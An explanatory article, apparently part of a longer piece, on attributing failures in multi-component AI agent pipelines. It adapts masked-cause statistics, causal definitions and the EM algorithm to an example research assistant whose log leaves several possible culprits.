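# Attributing failures in multi-component AI agent systems when the cause is only partly observed

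## Agent pipelines, their logs and the candidate set

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps by planning, calling tools such as a search engine or a calculator, looking at the results and revising what it does next. This is roughly the definition in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026). Many agents have several parts, and when such an agent gives a wrong answer, its developers want to know which part to repair. Researchers call the search for that part failure attribution. Often the records of the run rule out some parts but leave two or more that could have caused the failure.

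Statisticians call this situation a masked cause of failure. It arises in life tests, where engineers run machines until they break, and in medical data, where a record may show a death without its true cause (*Competing-Risk Cure Models*, 2026). According to *Reliability of components of coherent systems* (2017), Miyakawa solved the case of two components in 1984, and Usher and Hodgson extended the solution to three in 1988. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposed automated failure attribution for language-model agents as a new research area and introduced Who&When, a set of 184 annotated failures. No published study appears to have applied the statisticians' method to agent pipelines.

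### One failed run

One example of an agent pipeline is a research assistant with four parts. The planner is a language model that decides what to do next and writes the search queries and the final text. The retrieval component searches a collection of documents. The tool is a calculator. The monitor is a second language model that reads each draft answer and passes or blocks it.

A user asks by what percentage a town's population grew between 2010 and 2020. The town had 40,000 people in 2010 and 50,000 in 2020, so the right answer is 25 percent. The assistant answers 10 percent, and an engineer opens the log to find out why.

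| Step | Component | In the log | Not in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Model call, no error | The prompt and the search query |
| 2 | Retrieval | Search call, one document returned, no error | The query received and the document |
| 3 | Planner | Model call, no error | The prompt and the model's reasoning |
| 4 | Calculator | Inputs 40,000 and 44,000, result 10 percent | Nothing that matters here |
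| 5 | Planner | Draft answer, "10 percent" | The prompt |
| 6 | Monitor | Verdict, "pass" | The reason for the verdict |

The calculator did its arithmetic correctly, so the engineer can rule it out. The error was in its input of 44,000, which was the town's population in 2015. Three explanations fit the log. The planner may have searched for the wrong year. It may have searched for the right year and got the wrong page back from retrieval. Or retrieval may have returned the right page and the planner copied the wrong line. The planner is at fault in the first and third explanations and retrieval is at fault in the second, but nothing in the log makes any one of them more likely than the others.

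This run illustrates most of the terms needed to describe such cases. A component is a functional part of the pipeline. In this run, the components are the planner, retrieval, the calculator call and the monitor. A component need not be an agent. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) count both the members of a team of agents and the planning and tool-use modules of a single agent as components. The trace is the recorded sequence of steps, inputs, outputs and events of one run. The table above is a trace with little detail.

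The origin is the component or step where the failure was introduced, which in this run is step 1, 2 or 3. The symptom is the component or step where the failure first becomes visible, here the draft answer at step 5. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives much the same definition, with a wrong final answer as one of its examples. The monitor let a wrong answer through, but whether that makes it a cause depends on the definition of "cause". For now, "cause" means the origin, so the monitor is not a cause, because it acted after the failure was introduced.

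The diagnoser is whatever turns a trace into a list of possible causes. Here it is an engineer, but it could also be a fixed rule or another language model. The list is called the candidate set, and it contains the components that the available evidence has not ruled out as the cause of one failure. For the failed run, it is {planner, retrieval}. The cause is masked when the candidate set has two or more components and nothing more is known. In *Masked Causes of Failure in Series Systems*, Towell (2026) adds that the diagnoser has identified the cause exactly when the set has only one component, and that the cause is fully masked when the set contains every component, since the diagnosis has then contributed nothing.

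*Reliability Estimation in Coherent Systems* (2018) contains similar data on computer hard drives that engineers followed for four years. A drive could fail because of its electronics, the way the head flies over the disc, or the magnetics of the head and disc. The engineers found the cause for some drives, but could only narrow it to a subset of the three for others.

### Why the log leaves more than one suspect

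Gaps like those in the assistant's log can result from default settings. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does while it runs, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* set out what a record of a model call should contain. By default, the record omits the instructions, inputs and outputs because they are bulky and often contain private data. The text of a search query, the documents it returns, and the arguments and results of a tool call are also optional. The assistant's developers had turned on recording for the calculator and the final draft, and left the other settings at their defaults.

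Failures are much harder to attribute when logs omit agents' inputs. Chen and colleagues examined the 184 failures in Who&When, whose logs record each agent's outputs but not its inputs, and judged that a developer could not reliably attribute at least 21 percent of them. They then collected 220 failures of their own with full traces. Their main attribution method, itself a language-model agent, identified the right step in 30 percent of these, but in only 17 percent when they removed the inputs and the description of the system. The language models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, the method usually failed to identify the right step even with full traces, so better logging would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

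A second difficulty is that an agent's errors often produce no error message. A conventional program that divides by zero stops and reports the line where it happened, whereas an agent that has a wrong figure continues with its task. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses human-verified labels that mark each step of a run as correct or incorrect. In 84.1 percent of the failed coding and computer-use runs, the final step was correct, so someone who read only the end of such a trace would find no error.

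The distance from a failure's origin to its symptom is harder to measure, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) estimates it. Across 88 failed runs of two kinds of multi-agent system, the median distance was 5.5 steps, or about two thirds of the run. A language model annotated the runs, and nobody has yet checked a sample by hand. In 59 percent of runs, the origin it chose was within one step of the step that human annotators had marked as decisive. This is moderate support for its annotations, since "origin" and "decisive step" do not mean quite the same thing. Every component that acted before the symptom is a candidate until evidence in the trace rules it out, so a longer gap usually means more candidates.

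In deployed systems the delay can run to weeks. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers 22 incidents in one production system, which took between 13 hours and 60 days to be discovered, mostly by a person who noticed something odd in what users see. The range could differ in other systems. But silent errors were also the largest group of symptoms in the bug reports studied in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), with 108 reports across four widely used agent projects.

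Some parts of a pipeline belong to other organizations. If the assistant's retrieval is a search company's service, the engineer can log the request and the reply but cannot inspect the index or the ranking. The same is true of agents that run on another firm's servers. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* describe how to record a call to a remote agent from the caller's side. The open web raises a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues report that their annotators could not tell from a trace alone whether information was missing from a website or the agent had failed to pick it up, so they had to visit each website the agent had used.

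Running the question again with more detailed logging may not recover what the first log missed, because language models choose their words partly by chance. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models the same 19 tasks ten times each. The models mostly called the same tools in the same order (an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the arguments they passed to those tools varied more (0.69). A second run of the research assistant will probably search and then calculate, as the first did, but it may well use a different search query, and the first log did not record the original one.

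The outcome can also change between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a fixed set of 500 tasks. With five attempts per task, one agent solved 52.9 percent of the tasks at least once but only 15.5 percent every time. For a stronger agent the figures were 76.2 and 49.1 percent, a smaller but still large gap. Runs differed even at temperature zero, where a model should always pick its most probable next word, because the software that serves the model introduces small numerical differences. If the engineer repeats the population question and gets 25 percent, the planner may have written a better query, or retrieval may have ranked the pages differently. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, make the more general point that a developer may be unable to tell whether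 such a failure comes from a real defect, chance, or some condition in the environment.

### Two questions about cause

Somebody investigating an incident wants to know which component caused that failure, while a developer deciding what to work on next month wants to know what share of all failures each component causes, called its cause share. Statisticians have long treated these as separate questions. *Survival with competing risks and masked causes of failures* (Flehinger, Reiser and Yashchin, 1998) lists the proportion of failures due to each risk and the probability that each suspect caused a particular masked failure as separate results of its method.

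A developer can have a good estimate of the share of failures each component causes without knowing which component caused a particular run to fail. Say the research assistant has failed 1,000 times. In 200 of these failures, the log shows that the calculator broke down. In the other 800, the candidate set is {planner, retrieval}. The developers audit 100 of the 800, chosen at random, by investigating each one more closely until they have established the true cause. They find the planner at fault in 70 and retrieval in 30.

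From this they can estimate that the planner causes about 70 percent of the 800 failures, or 560, which is 56 percent of the total. Retrieval causes about 24 percent of the total and the calculator about 20 percent. Sampling error on the planner's share is roughly plus or minus seven percentage points, so the estimate is precise enough to decide which component to work on.

Suppose the population question was not among the 100 audited failures. The developers would then know only that the planner was at fault with a probability of about 0.7. If they blamed the planner for all 700 unaudited failures, they would be wrong in about 210 cases, and they would not know which ones. A larger audit would make the 0.7 estimate more precise, but only further evidence about a particular unaudited run, such as a saved copy of its search query, could move the probability for that run towards 1.

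### Likelihood, with a coin

Estimating a cause share from masked failures takes three statistical ideas, all of which can be illustrated with a coin. One is a probability model, which describes how chance produces the data and includes one or more unknown numbers. For a bent coin, the model might be that each toss has the same unknown probability p of coming up heads, and that no toss affects another.

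Somebody tosses the coin ten times and gets seven heads and three tails. For any proposed value of p, the model gives the probability of exactly that sequence:

L(p) = p⁷ (1 − p)³

With the data fixed and p free to vary, the expression is the likelihood of p. It is about 0.0010 at p = 0.5, 0.0022 at p = 0.7 and 0.0005 at p = 0.9. The maximum likelihood estimate is the value of p at which the likelihood is greatest, which for this coin is 0.7, the fraction of heads. The likelihood compares how well different values of p account for the same ten tosses, and it is not the probability that p equals 0.7.

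The audit has the same form, with "planner" in place of heads and "retrieval" in place of tails. A count of 70 "planner" results out of 100 gives a maximum likelihood estimate of 0.7 for the planner's share of the masked failures.

A masked failure that nobody has audited is like a coin toss with a coffee stain over the result, where the list says only "heads or tails". If the stains fell at random, the legible tosses alone would still give about the right estimate of the probability of heads. But suppose stains land more often on heads, and four of the seven heads are illegible while all three tails are clear. The legible tosses are then three heads and three tails, and the estimate drops from 0.7 to 0.5. The count is correct, and nothing on the list shows the bias. For the same reason, a likelihood for masked failures needs assumptions about how the candidate sets arise as well as about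 how the components fail, and the standard method relies on three such conditions.

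## What it means for a component to have caused a failure

Using the candidate set {planner, retrieval} assumes that exactly one of the two components caused the failure. A coin toss whose recorded result is hidden by a coffee stain still came up either heads or tails, but a failed run can contain several mistakes, and which of them counts as the cause depends on the definition. People who label agent failures use several definitions, under which different components can count as the cause of the same failure.

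Suppose we find the full record of the population question, and it contains three mistakes. At step 1, the planner misspelled the town's name in its search query, which made no difference because the search engine corrected it. At step 2, retrieval received a query for 2020 and returned the page for 2015, which carried no date. The planner used that page's figure of 44,000 with no indication that it was out of date. At step 6, the monitor passed the draft without comparing its figures with a census table, although it had instructions to check every figure this way and send a wrong draft back to the planner. If it had sent the draft back, the planner's second search would have found the right page.

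### The first error and the decisive error

The simplest definition is that the cause is the earliest mistake, which in this run is the planner's misspelling. This definition is easy to apply, but it can attribute a failure to a mistake that had no effect.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this in Who&When by asking whether a correction would have saved the run. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take a mistake at step t, replace it with a correct action and call the resulting run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The mistake is a decisive error if

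Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest is the cause.

Whether a mistake at step t counts as decisive depends on what happens after step t in the corrected run. Zhang and colleagues leave the earlier steps unchanged and have the later ones "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, this rule makes almost any first mistake decisive. If somebody corrects the misspelling and then makes every later step correct, the assistant will answer 25 percent.

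*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method for finding the responsible step, uses a version without this problem. It corrects one step and lets the system continue from there, even if the system makes mistakes later. Correcting the misspelling now changes nothing, because retrieval still returns the wrong page. Correcting either retrieval or the monitor leads to the right answer, but retrieval's mistake came first, so retrieval is the cause.

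Language models behave differently from run to run, so a correction may prevent the failure in one re-execution but not in the next. The definition therefore needs a threshold for how often the correction must succeed. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) requires a proposed repair to succeed in at least two of three repetitions.

### The step at which failure becomes inevitable

Chen and colleagues used a different rule to label their 220 failures. They looked for the earliest step after which every feasible continuation of the run ends in failure, and treated the component that acted at that step as the cause. In their example, one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier meant to detect such errors misses it. They attribute the failure to the verifier because the system could still have recovered until the verifier missed the error.

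By this rule, the monitor caused the failure in the population run. Retrieval would be the cause if the monitor's only job had been to block offensive language, or if blocking a draft had ended the run without an answer, because then nothing after step 2 could have prevented the failure. Applying the rule therefore requires knowing what each component is for and what the system does when a check catches an error, and a log that records only outputs may not contain either.

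The word "feasible" also needs interpretation. A language model could in principle write the correct number at any step by luck, so hardly any failure is strictly inevitable before the final answer. Chen and colleagues' appeal to roles deals with this in practice, because a check that a component was instructed to make counts as a chance of recovery, while a lucky guess presumably does not.

### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

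The definitions so far are specific to agents. Philosophers and computer scientists have a more general notion, the actual cause of a particular event, which they distinguish from general tendencies such as smoking causing cancer. They usually start with the but-for test from law, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A.

The but-for test has a well-known counterexample. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so Suzy's throw fails the test even though it plainly caused the breakage.

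Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition that handles such cases. It represents a situation as a set of variables, with equations for how they affect one another. The version in Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, has three conditions. An event X = x, which may combine several smaller events, is an actual cause of an outcome φ if:

1. X = x and φ both happened.
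2. There is a set of variables W, with actual values w, and an alternative value x′ for X, such that setting X to x′ while holding W at w prevents φ. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

In the bottle example, W is whether Billy's rock hits the bottle, and in fact it didn't. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays intact, so her throw is a cause. The bottle still breaks if we remove Billy's throw, so his is not a cause.

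For the population run, let M = 1 if the planner misspelled the name, R = 1 if retrieval returned the wrong page, V = 1 if the monitor skipped its check, and F = 1 if the user received a wrong answer. The equation for the outcome is

F = R × V

All four variables equal 1. Setting either R or V to 0, without holding anything else fixed, makes F equal 0, so retrieval's mistake and the monitor's mistake are both causes. The misspelling is not a cause because M does not appear in the equation. Halpern proves that any single event that passes the but-for test is a cause under the original 2001 definition, its 2005 update and his own modification, so the choice of definition does not matter here.

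The original version is more permissive in its second condition. It allows W to take values that it did not actually have, such as Billy not throwing, provided that X = x would still have been enough to bring about φ in that imagined situation. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use this to turn causation into a matter of degree:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on X. An event that is not a cause has responsibility 0. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five voters would have to switch sides before the result depended on any one vote, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters who chose the winner has responsibility 1. In the population run, nothing else has to change before the outcome depends on retrieval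 or on the monitor, so each has responsibility 1.

A cause in this sense need not be a mistake. If the causal model also had a variable for the figure that the planner gave the calculator, that figure would be a cause too, even though the planner had no reason to doubt it. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that equations alone cannot capture people's causal judgments and added a theory of what normally happens. For an agent pipeline, a specification of what each component should do could serve as that theory.

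### When one run contains two errors

The definitions also give different results for two kinds of run. In both examples below, the assistant may search only once per question, and the monitor checks only for offensive language.

In one run, either of two errors is enough to cause failure. Retrieval returns the 2015 page, and the planner then divides the increase by the later population instead of the earlier one. The assistant answers 9 percent. Correcting only retrieval would give 20 percent and correcting only the planner would give 10 percent, so the run would still fail in either case.

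In another run, two errors are harmful only together. The planner leaves the year out of its query, and retrieval puts the 2015 page first, instead of the newest, whenever a query has no year. Correcting either error alone would give the right answer.

| Definition | Population run | Each error sufficient | Harmful only together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First error | Planner | Retrieval | Planner |
| Earliest decisive error, later steps made correct | Planner | Retrieval | Planner |
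| Earliest decisive error, system re-executed | Retrieval | None | Planner |
| Step at which failure becomes inevitable | Monitor | Retrieval | Retrieval |
| Actual cause, original version | Retrieval and monitor | Retrieval and planner | Planner and retrieval |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 each | 1/2 each | 1 each |

When each error is sufficient for the failure, re-execution finds no decisive error. Jin and colleagues describe the root cause as unique by definition, but here there is no decisive error to pick as the earliest. In a real system, the result could also vary by chance. If the planner happened to divide by the right number on a re-execution, retrieval's mistake would be decisive in that repetition. Under Halpern's modified definition, neither error alone is a cause, but each is part of a single cause made up of both.

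When the errors cause a failure only together, both are decisive, and the planner counts as the cause only because its step came first. Under Chen and colleagues' formula, the cause is retrieval, because the run could still have succeeded after the planner's poor query. In the population run, a wrong page and a missed check also caused a wrong answer only together. Any failure that a working check would have prevented has at least two but-for causes.

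A responsibility of 1/2 is easy to confuse with a probability of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern describe a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which. That marksman has responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10, which is his expected responsibility given what he knew before firing. A masked cause resembles this case, because there is one cause and the investigator does not know which it is. More logging can help there, but it doesn't help when two errors are each sufficient for the failure, because the investigator may know everything about the run and still have two causes.

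### How far annotators agree

These differences would matter little in practice if most real failures had one obvious cause. One way to find out is to check whether different people labeling the same run choose the same step.

For Who&When, three experts divided up the failures and marked the labels they were unsure about, 15 to 30 percent of them depending on the expert. They then discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed. Their written guidelines differ from the formula for a decisive error. If several agents made mistakes, the annotators were to pick the agent with the most serious mistake, and if no agent made an obvious mistake, they were still to pick one. Every failure is therefore attributed to exactly one agent.

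Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 of the Who&When runs and judged the labels of 14 to be uncertain. In nine of those 14, the system had made several attempts at the task. One run contained four attempts to find a web page, which involved scrolling through a site, using its calendar and trying to work out the page's address. The labelled step is in the first attempt, where the browsing agent did not scroll to the bottom as instructed. Success on any of the four attempts would have saved the run, so the run failed only because all four did, and labelling the first is a convention.

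In five of the uncertain runs, Ma and colleagues could not separate the faults of two agents. During the second attempt at finding the web page, for example, the coordinating agent told the browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. In seven runs they saw no clear error at the labelled step. Some runs had more than one of these problems. GPT-5 chose the labelled step in 53 percent of the 15 runs with clear labels and 7 percent of the 14 with uncertain ones. For GPT-4o the figures were 44 and 24 percent. Poor labels could explain these differences, but the uncertain runs may also have been harder to diagnose, and the sample is small, with 29 runs reviewed by one team.

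Chen and colleagues report how well their annotators agreed in the first round of labelling, before any discussion. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step. This means the annotators disagreed about 28 percent as often as chance would predict on components and 36 percent as often on steps. This is fairly good agreement, and it suggests that a detailed rule and full traces help. But it is unclear how many traces these figures are based on, because alpha requires at least two labels for the same trace, and Chen and colleagues also say that they distributed the traces evenly among the three annotators. The annotators later reached unanimity through discussion, so it is not further evidence that each failure had one cause.

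Language models also disagree about which step caused a failure. To build a training set, Jin and colleagues used three of them (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6) to label the root-cause step in each of 1,496 failed runs. The valid labels were unanimous for 766 runs, or 51 percent. Two of the three models agreed on another 346, and the remaining 384 went to manual review. The models read the logs without re-executing anything, so even a unanimous label does not establish which error was decisive. Their agreement could also reflect a shared bias, such as a preference for early steps.

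All of these projects asked for one answer per run. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that allows several. Its 289 runs come from 121 system configurations. Three experts, hired after interviews and a trial task, each spent about 115 hours marking every step as failure-inducing or not and writing down what was wrong and what the agent should have done. They worked independently and were not asked to reach a consensus.

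Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2 percent, two marked 27.8 percent, and one marked 56.1 percent. So when one expert marked a step, any given colleague had also marked it a little under half the time. Some of the disagreement was about how the agents should have approached the task. In one example, one analyst expects the system to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code, so they place the first mistake at different steps.

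These figures are weaker evidence for multiple causes than they look. The experts could mark any number of steps and didn't have to consider whether correcting a step would have saved the run. A step that only one expert marked may therefore be a harmless slip that the other two ignored, or a real error that they overlooked. Errors are easy to overlook in long runs, and runs in the larger part of the benchmark averaged 33 steps. Still, if all three experts would mark a single obvious cause, such causes are uncommon among the steps that experts regard as faults.

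The benchmark preserves the disagreement by ranking the steps of each run by how many experts marked them. It scores a language model on how closely its ranking matches the experts', with 1 as a perfect score. On the longer runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and random ranking scored 0.13. On the shorter runs, they scored 0.79 and 0.31. In and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks understated how well models attribute failures by marking reasonable answers wrong. That is plausible, but comparing the results cannot settle it, because this benchmark scores rankings and the earlier ones report the percentage of single steps a model gets right.

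Some benchmarks avoid the need for judgment by planting the error. As Jin and colleagues describe it, *Who&When Pro* inserts a mistake into a successful run and keeps the result only if the run then fails. Because the run succeeded without the planted mistake, the mistake passes the but-for test. For the same reason, these runs cannot contain a second error that would have caused the failure without the planted one, although failures in ordinary use can.

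### The case for a single label

People who use single labels can accept all of this and reply that a label is for repairing the system. Chen and colleagues describe attribution as a task developers do to improve the system, and a developer has to choose what to fix first. People also ordinarily single out one cause. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain events, reports that they tend to prefer the cause they consider most responsible. In one experiment it describes, Chockler and Halpern's measure was better than a simple but-for model at predicting how participants would assign responsibility within a group. Even In and colleagues, who reject the single label, use their experts' marks to rank repairs by priority.

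The reply works well when only one correction would save the run. It is acceptable when two errors cause the failure only together, because repairing either component prevents it and the developer can choose the easier repair. It does not work when either error alone would cause the failure, because a developer who repairs only the labelled component will see the same question fail again.

It is also unclear which rule finds the most useful repair. In the population run, developers would repair retrieval if they chose the earliest decisive error, but the monitor if they followed Chen and colleagues' rule. A better monitor might catch errors from every other component, or it might be expensive and block many correct answers. Finding out would require making each repair and counting the failures that remain over many runs. None of these labelling studies compares the rules this way, so the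 claim that a single label identifies the best place to repair is reasonable but untested.

### What a cause share measures

An agent carries on after a mistake, so the share of failures attributed to each component depends on the rule for assigning causes. A machine that stops as soon as one part fails needs no such rule, because the part that failed is the cause.

Take the assistant's 1,000 failures again, and suppose the audit found the earliest decisive error in each case. The planner then has about 560 failures, retrieval 240 and the calculator 200. Now suppose that the monitor should have caught 300 of the 1,000, of which 180 began with the planner, 70 with retrieval and 50 with the calculator. If every failure has one decisive error, with or without a missed check, three rules give these shares:

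| Rule | Planner | Retrieval | Calculator | Monitor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error | 56% | 24% | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Step at which failure becomes inevitable | 38% | 17% | 15% | 30% | 100% |
| Every but-for cause | 56% | 24% | 20% | 30% | 130% |

Changing the attribution rule moves the monitor from no failures to the second-largest share, even though the failures are the same. A larger audit would reduce the sampling error in each row but not the differences between rows. A statement such as "the planner causes 56 percent of failures" is therefore incomplete without the rule. Once the rule is specified, the percentage is a fact about the system that a developer can estimate.

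The method for masked causes requires exactly one cause per failure, so it cannot use the but-for row as it stands. Degrees of responsibility do not help directly, because they do not always add up to 1. For example, they add up to 2 when two errors are harmful only together. One solution is to treat a combination, such as "planner and retrieval, each sufficient", as an additional cause with its own share. The shares then add up to 1, but each added category needs enough failures for a reliable estimate.

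The diagnoser and the audit also have to follow the same rule for assigning cause. If the engineer builds candidate sets by looking for where an error began, but the auditors blame missed checks, the auditors will sometimes name the monitor when the candidate set was {planner, retrieval}. The set would then appear to have missed the true cause, although both parties had read the run correctly. From here on, the cause of a failure means its origin, which is the earliest error that re-executing the system shows to be decisive. Failures with no such error are a separate category.

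## The likelihood of a failure whose cause is masked

Once a stated rule defines a single cause for each failure, such as the earliest decisive error, developers can estimate the share of failures due to each cause from the candidate sets (the possible causes of each failure) in their logs. The simplest version of the method ignores time and uses only whether each run succeeded or failed, along with the candidate set for each failure. *Inference about defects in the presence of masking* (Flehinger, Reiser and Yashchin, 1996) uses this kind of data for machines that malfunction when any one component has a defect.

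In a new version of the research assistant, the planner writes a search query, retrieval returns a page, and a tool reads the figures off the page. Every wrong answer comes from a bad query, a wrong page returned for a good query, or a misread figure on the right page. To save space, the logging software randomly leaves out the query in some runs and the page in others, but never both in the same run.

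If the log contains a wrong page but no query, the engineer cannot tell whether the planner or retrieval was at fault, and reports {planner, retrieval}. If it contains a good query but no page, the engineer reports {retrieval, tool}. In every other case, the engineer can identify the cause from the log. For example, a bad query shows that the planner was at fault even when the page is missing.

### The probability of a candidate set

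Let pⱼ be the cause share of component j, with the shares adding up to 1. When component j causes a failure, the diagnoser reports the candidate set c with probability Pr(c | j), called the masking probability. For the assistant, Pr({planner, retrieval} | planner) is the probability that the engineer reports {planner, retrieval} when the planner caused the failure.

Different causes can lead to the same report, so the overall probability of a set adds up the ways it can arise:

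Pr(c) = Σ pⱼ Pr(c | j), summed over all components j

If the runs are independent of one another, the likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all the failures.

In this form the likelihood has too many unknowns. Three components can form seven candidate sets, so each of the three causes has seven masking probabilities, six of which are free because all seven must add up to 1. With the two free shares, that makes 20 unknowns. The data consist of only seven counts, one for each set, and six of those are free once we know the total. Many combinations of shares and masking probabilities would therefore fit the counts equally well.

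### Three conditions that simplify the sum

*Masked Causes of Failure in Series Systems*, a self-published synthesis of earlier work, sets out three conditions that together remove the masking probabilities. It traces the conditions to Miyakawa's 1984 paper.

The containment condition (C1) is that the candidate set always includes the true cause. Pr(c | j) is then zero for every component outside the set, and the sum shrinks to the set's own members:

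Pr(c) = Σ pⱼ Pr(c | j), summed over j in c

The tool's term drops out of the likelihood for {planner, retrieval}. Each cause can now produce only the four sets that contain it, which cuts the number of unknowns from 20 to 11.

Under the symmetry condition (C2), a reported set would have been equally probable whichever of its members was the cause. The assistant's logs meet this condition because the software drops the query just as often when the planner is at fault as when retrieval is. All members of a set then have the same masking probability, which we can call β꜀ and move outside the sum:

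Pr(c) = β꜀ Σ pⱼ, summed over j in c

The six remaining unknowns are two shares and one β for each of the four sets with more than one member. (The β for a single-member set follows from the others, since the masking probabilities for each cause add up to 1.) Six free counts are just enough to estimate six unknowns.

The parameter-independence condition (C3) is that the masking probabilities do not depend on the quantities we want to estimate, which here are the cause shares. A configuration file determines how often the assistant's software drops the query, and that setting would stay the same if retrieval became more reliable. As a function of the shares, β꜀ is then a constant. It changes the height of the likelihood but not the position of its peak, so we can leave it out. For n failures with candidate sets c₁ to cₙ, what remains is

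L(p) ∝ Π (Σ pⱼ, summed over j in cᵢ), multiplied over i = 1 to n

where ∝ means "proportional to". Each failure contributes the combined share of its suspects. If C3 did not hold, β꜀ could itself carry information about the shares and would have to stay in the formula.

Other diagnosers can also meet the three conditions. *Masked Causes of Failure in Series Systems* describes a device with two components on one circuit board and a third elsewhere. A test always shows whether the fault is on the board, and a closer inspection of the board finds the exact component with a fixed probability, whichever of the two has failed. *Masked Data Likelihood Model*, a tutorial for a software package, simulates a diagnoser that always includes the true cause in the candidate set and adds each of the other components with the same fixed probability. Both diagnosers meet the conditions by construction, but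 applying the conditions to real agent logs requires evidence that they hold there.

### One hundred failures

Suppose the assistant has failed 100 times, and the engineer has reported these candidate sets:

| Candidate set | Failures |
|---|---|
| {planner} | 20 |
| {retrieval} | 10 |
| {tool} | 10 |
| {planner, retrieval} | 30 |
| {retrieval, tool} | 30 |

The developers might drop the 60 masked failures. Of the remaining 40, the planner caused 20, retrieval 10 and the tool 10, so the estimated shares are 50, 25 and 25 percent.

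They might instead split each masked failure equally between the two components that may have caused it. The planner then has 20 + 15 = 35 failures, retrieval has 10 + 15 + 15 = 40 and the tool has 10 + 15 = 25.

For maximum likelihood, they write down one factor for each failure. With P, R and T for the planner, retrieval and the tool, the product is

L(p) ∝ p_P²⁰ × p_R¹⁰ × p_T¹⁰ × (p_P + p_R)³⁰ × (p_R + p_T)³⁰

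The likelihood is greatest when the shares are about 31.5, 50.7 and 17.8 percent. The last column below gives each answer's likelihood as a fraction of this maximum.

| Method | Planner | Retrieval | Tool | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the masked failures | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.001 |
| Split them equally | 35% | 40% | 25% | 0.30 |
| Maximum likelihood | 31.5% | 50.7% | 17.8% | 1 |

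The developers would repair the planner first if they dropped the masked failures, but retrieval first if they used either of the other methods. The counts are about 750 times less probable under the shares in the first row than under those in the last.

### Finding the maximum with the EM algorithm

The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm can find the maximum by alternating between two steps. The expectation step divides each group of masked failures among its suspects in proportion to the current estimates of their shares. The maximization step adds up the results and calculates new shares as if all the causes were known.

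EM starts with a share of one third for each component. The suspects in each masked set have equal shares in the first round, so each group of 30 failures splits into 15 and 15. The totals are 35 for the planner, 40 for retrieval and 25 for the tool. Equal splitting is therefore the same as stopping EM after one round.

The second round uses the new shares. The planner's part of the 30 {planner, retrieval} failures is now

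30 × 35 / (35 + 40) = 14

and retrieval's part is 16. Of the 30 {retrieval, tool} failures, retrieval gets 30 × 40 / (40 + 25), or about 18.5, and the tool gets 11.5. Adding the failures with a known cause gives 34 for the planner, 44.5 for retrieval and 21.5 for the tool. Further rounds continue in the same direction:

| Round | {planner, retrieval} splits into | {retrieval, tool} splits into | Planner | Retrieval | Tool |
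|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 and 15 | 15 and 15 | 35.0% | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 14.0 and 16.0 | 18.5 and 11.5 | 34.0% | 44.5% | 21.5% |
| 3 | 13.0 and 17.0 | 20.2 and 9.8 | 33.0% | 47.2% | 19.8% |
| 10 | 11.5 and 18.5 | 22.2 and 7.8 | 31.5% | 50.7% | 17.8% |

After ten rounds, the shares no longer change in the first decimal place.

Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977), in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*, named the algorithm and gave its general theory. They noted that others had proposed it many times for special cases, and that Hartley had published similar examples in 1958. Their introductory example has the same structure as the assistant's failures. It sorts 197 animals into four categories, and the category with 125 animals combines two underlying types. The algorithm repeatedly splits the 125 using the current estimate of a genetic parameter, then re-estimates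 the parameter. Starting from 0.5, the estimate moves to 0.608, then 0.624, and settles at 0.627.

They also proved that the likelihood never falls from one round to the next. EM can still miss the highest point, because a likelihood can have several peaks. The likelihood for the 100 failures has only one peak, so EM reaches it from any starting point that gives every component a positive share.

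### Why retrieval moves from joint last to first

Few failures are known to come from retrieval because retrieval failures are the hardest to identify. A planner failure can be identified whenever the log contains the query, and a tool failure whenever it contains the page, but a retrieval failure can be identified only when the log contains both.

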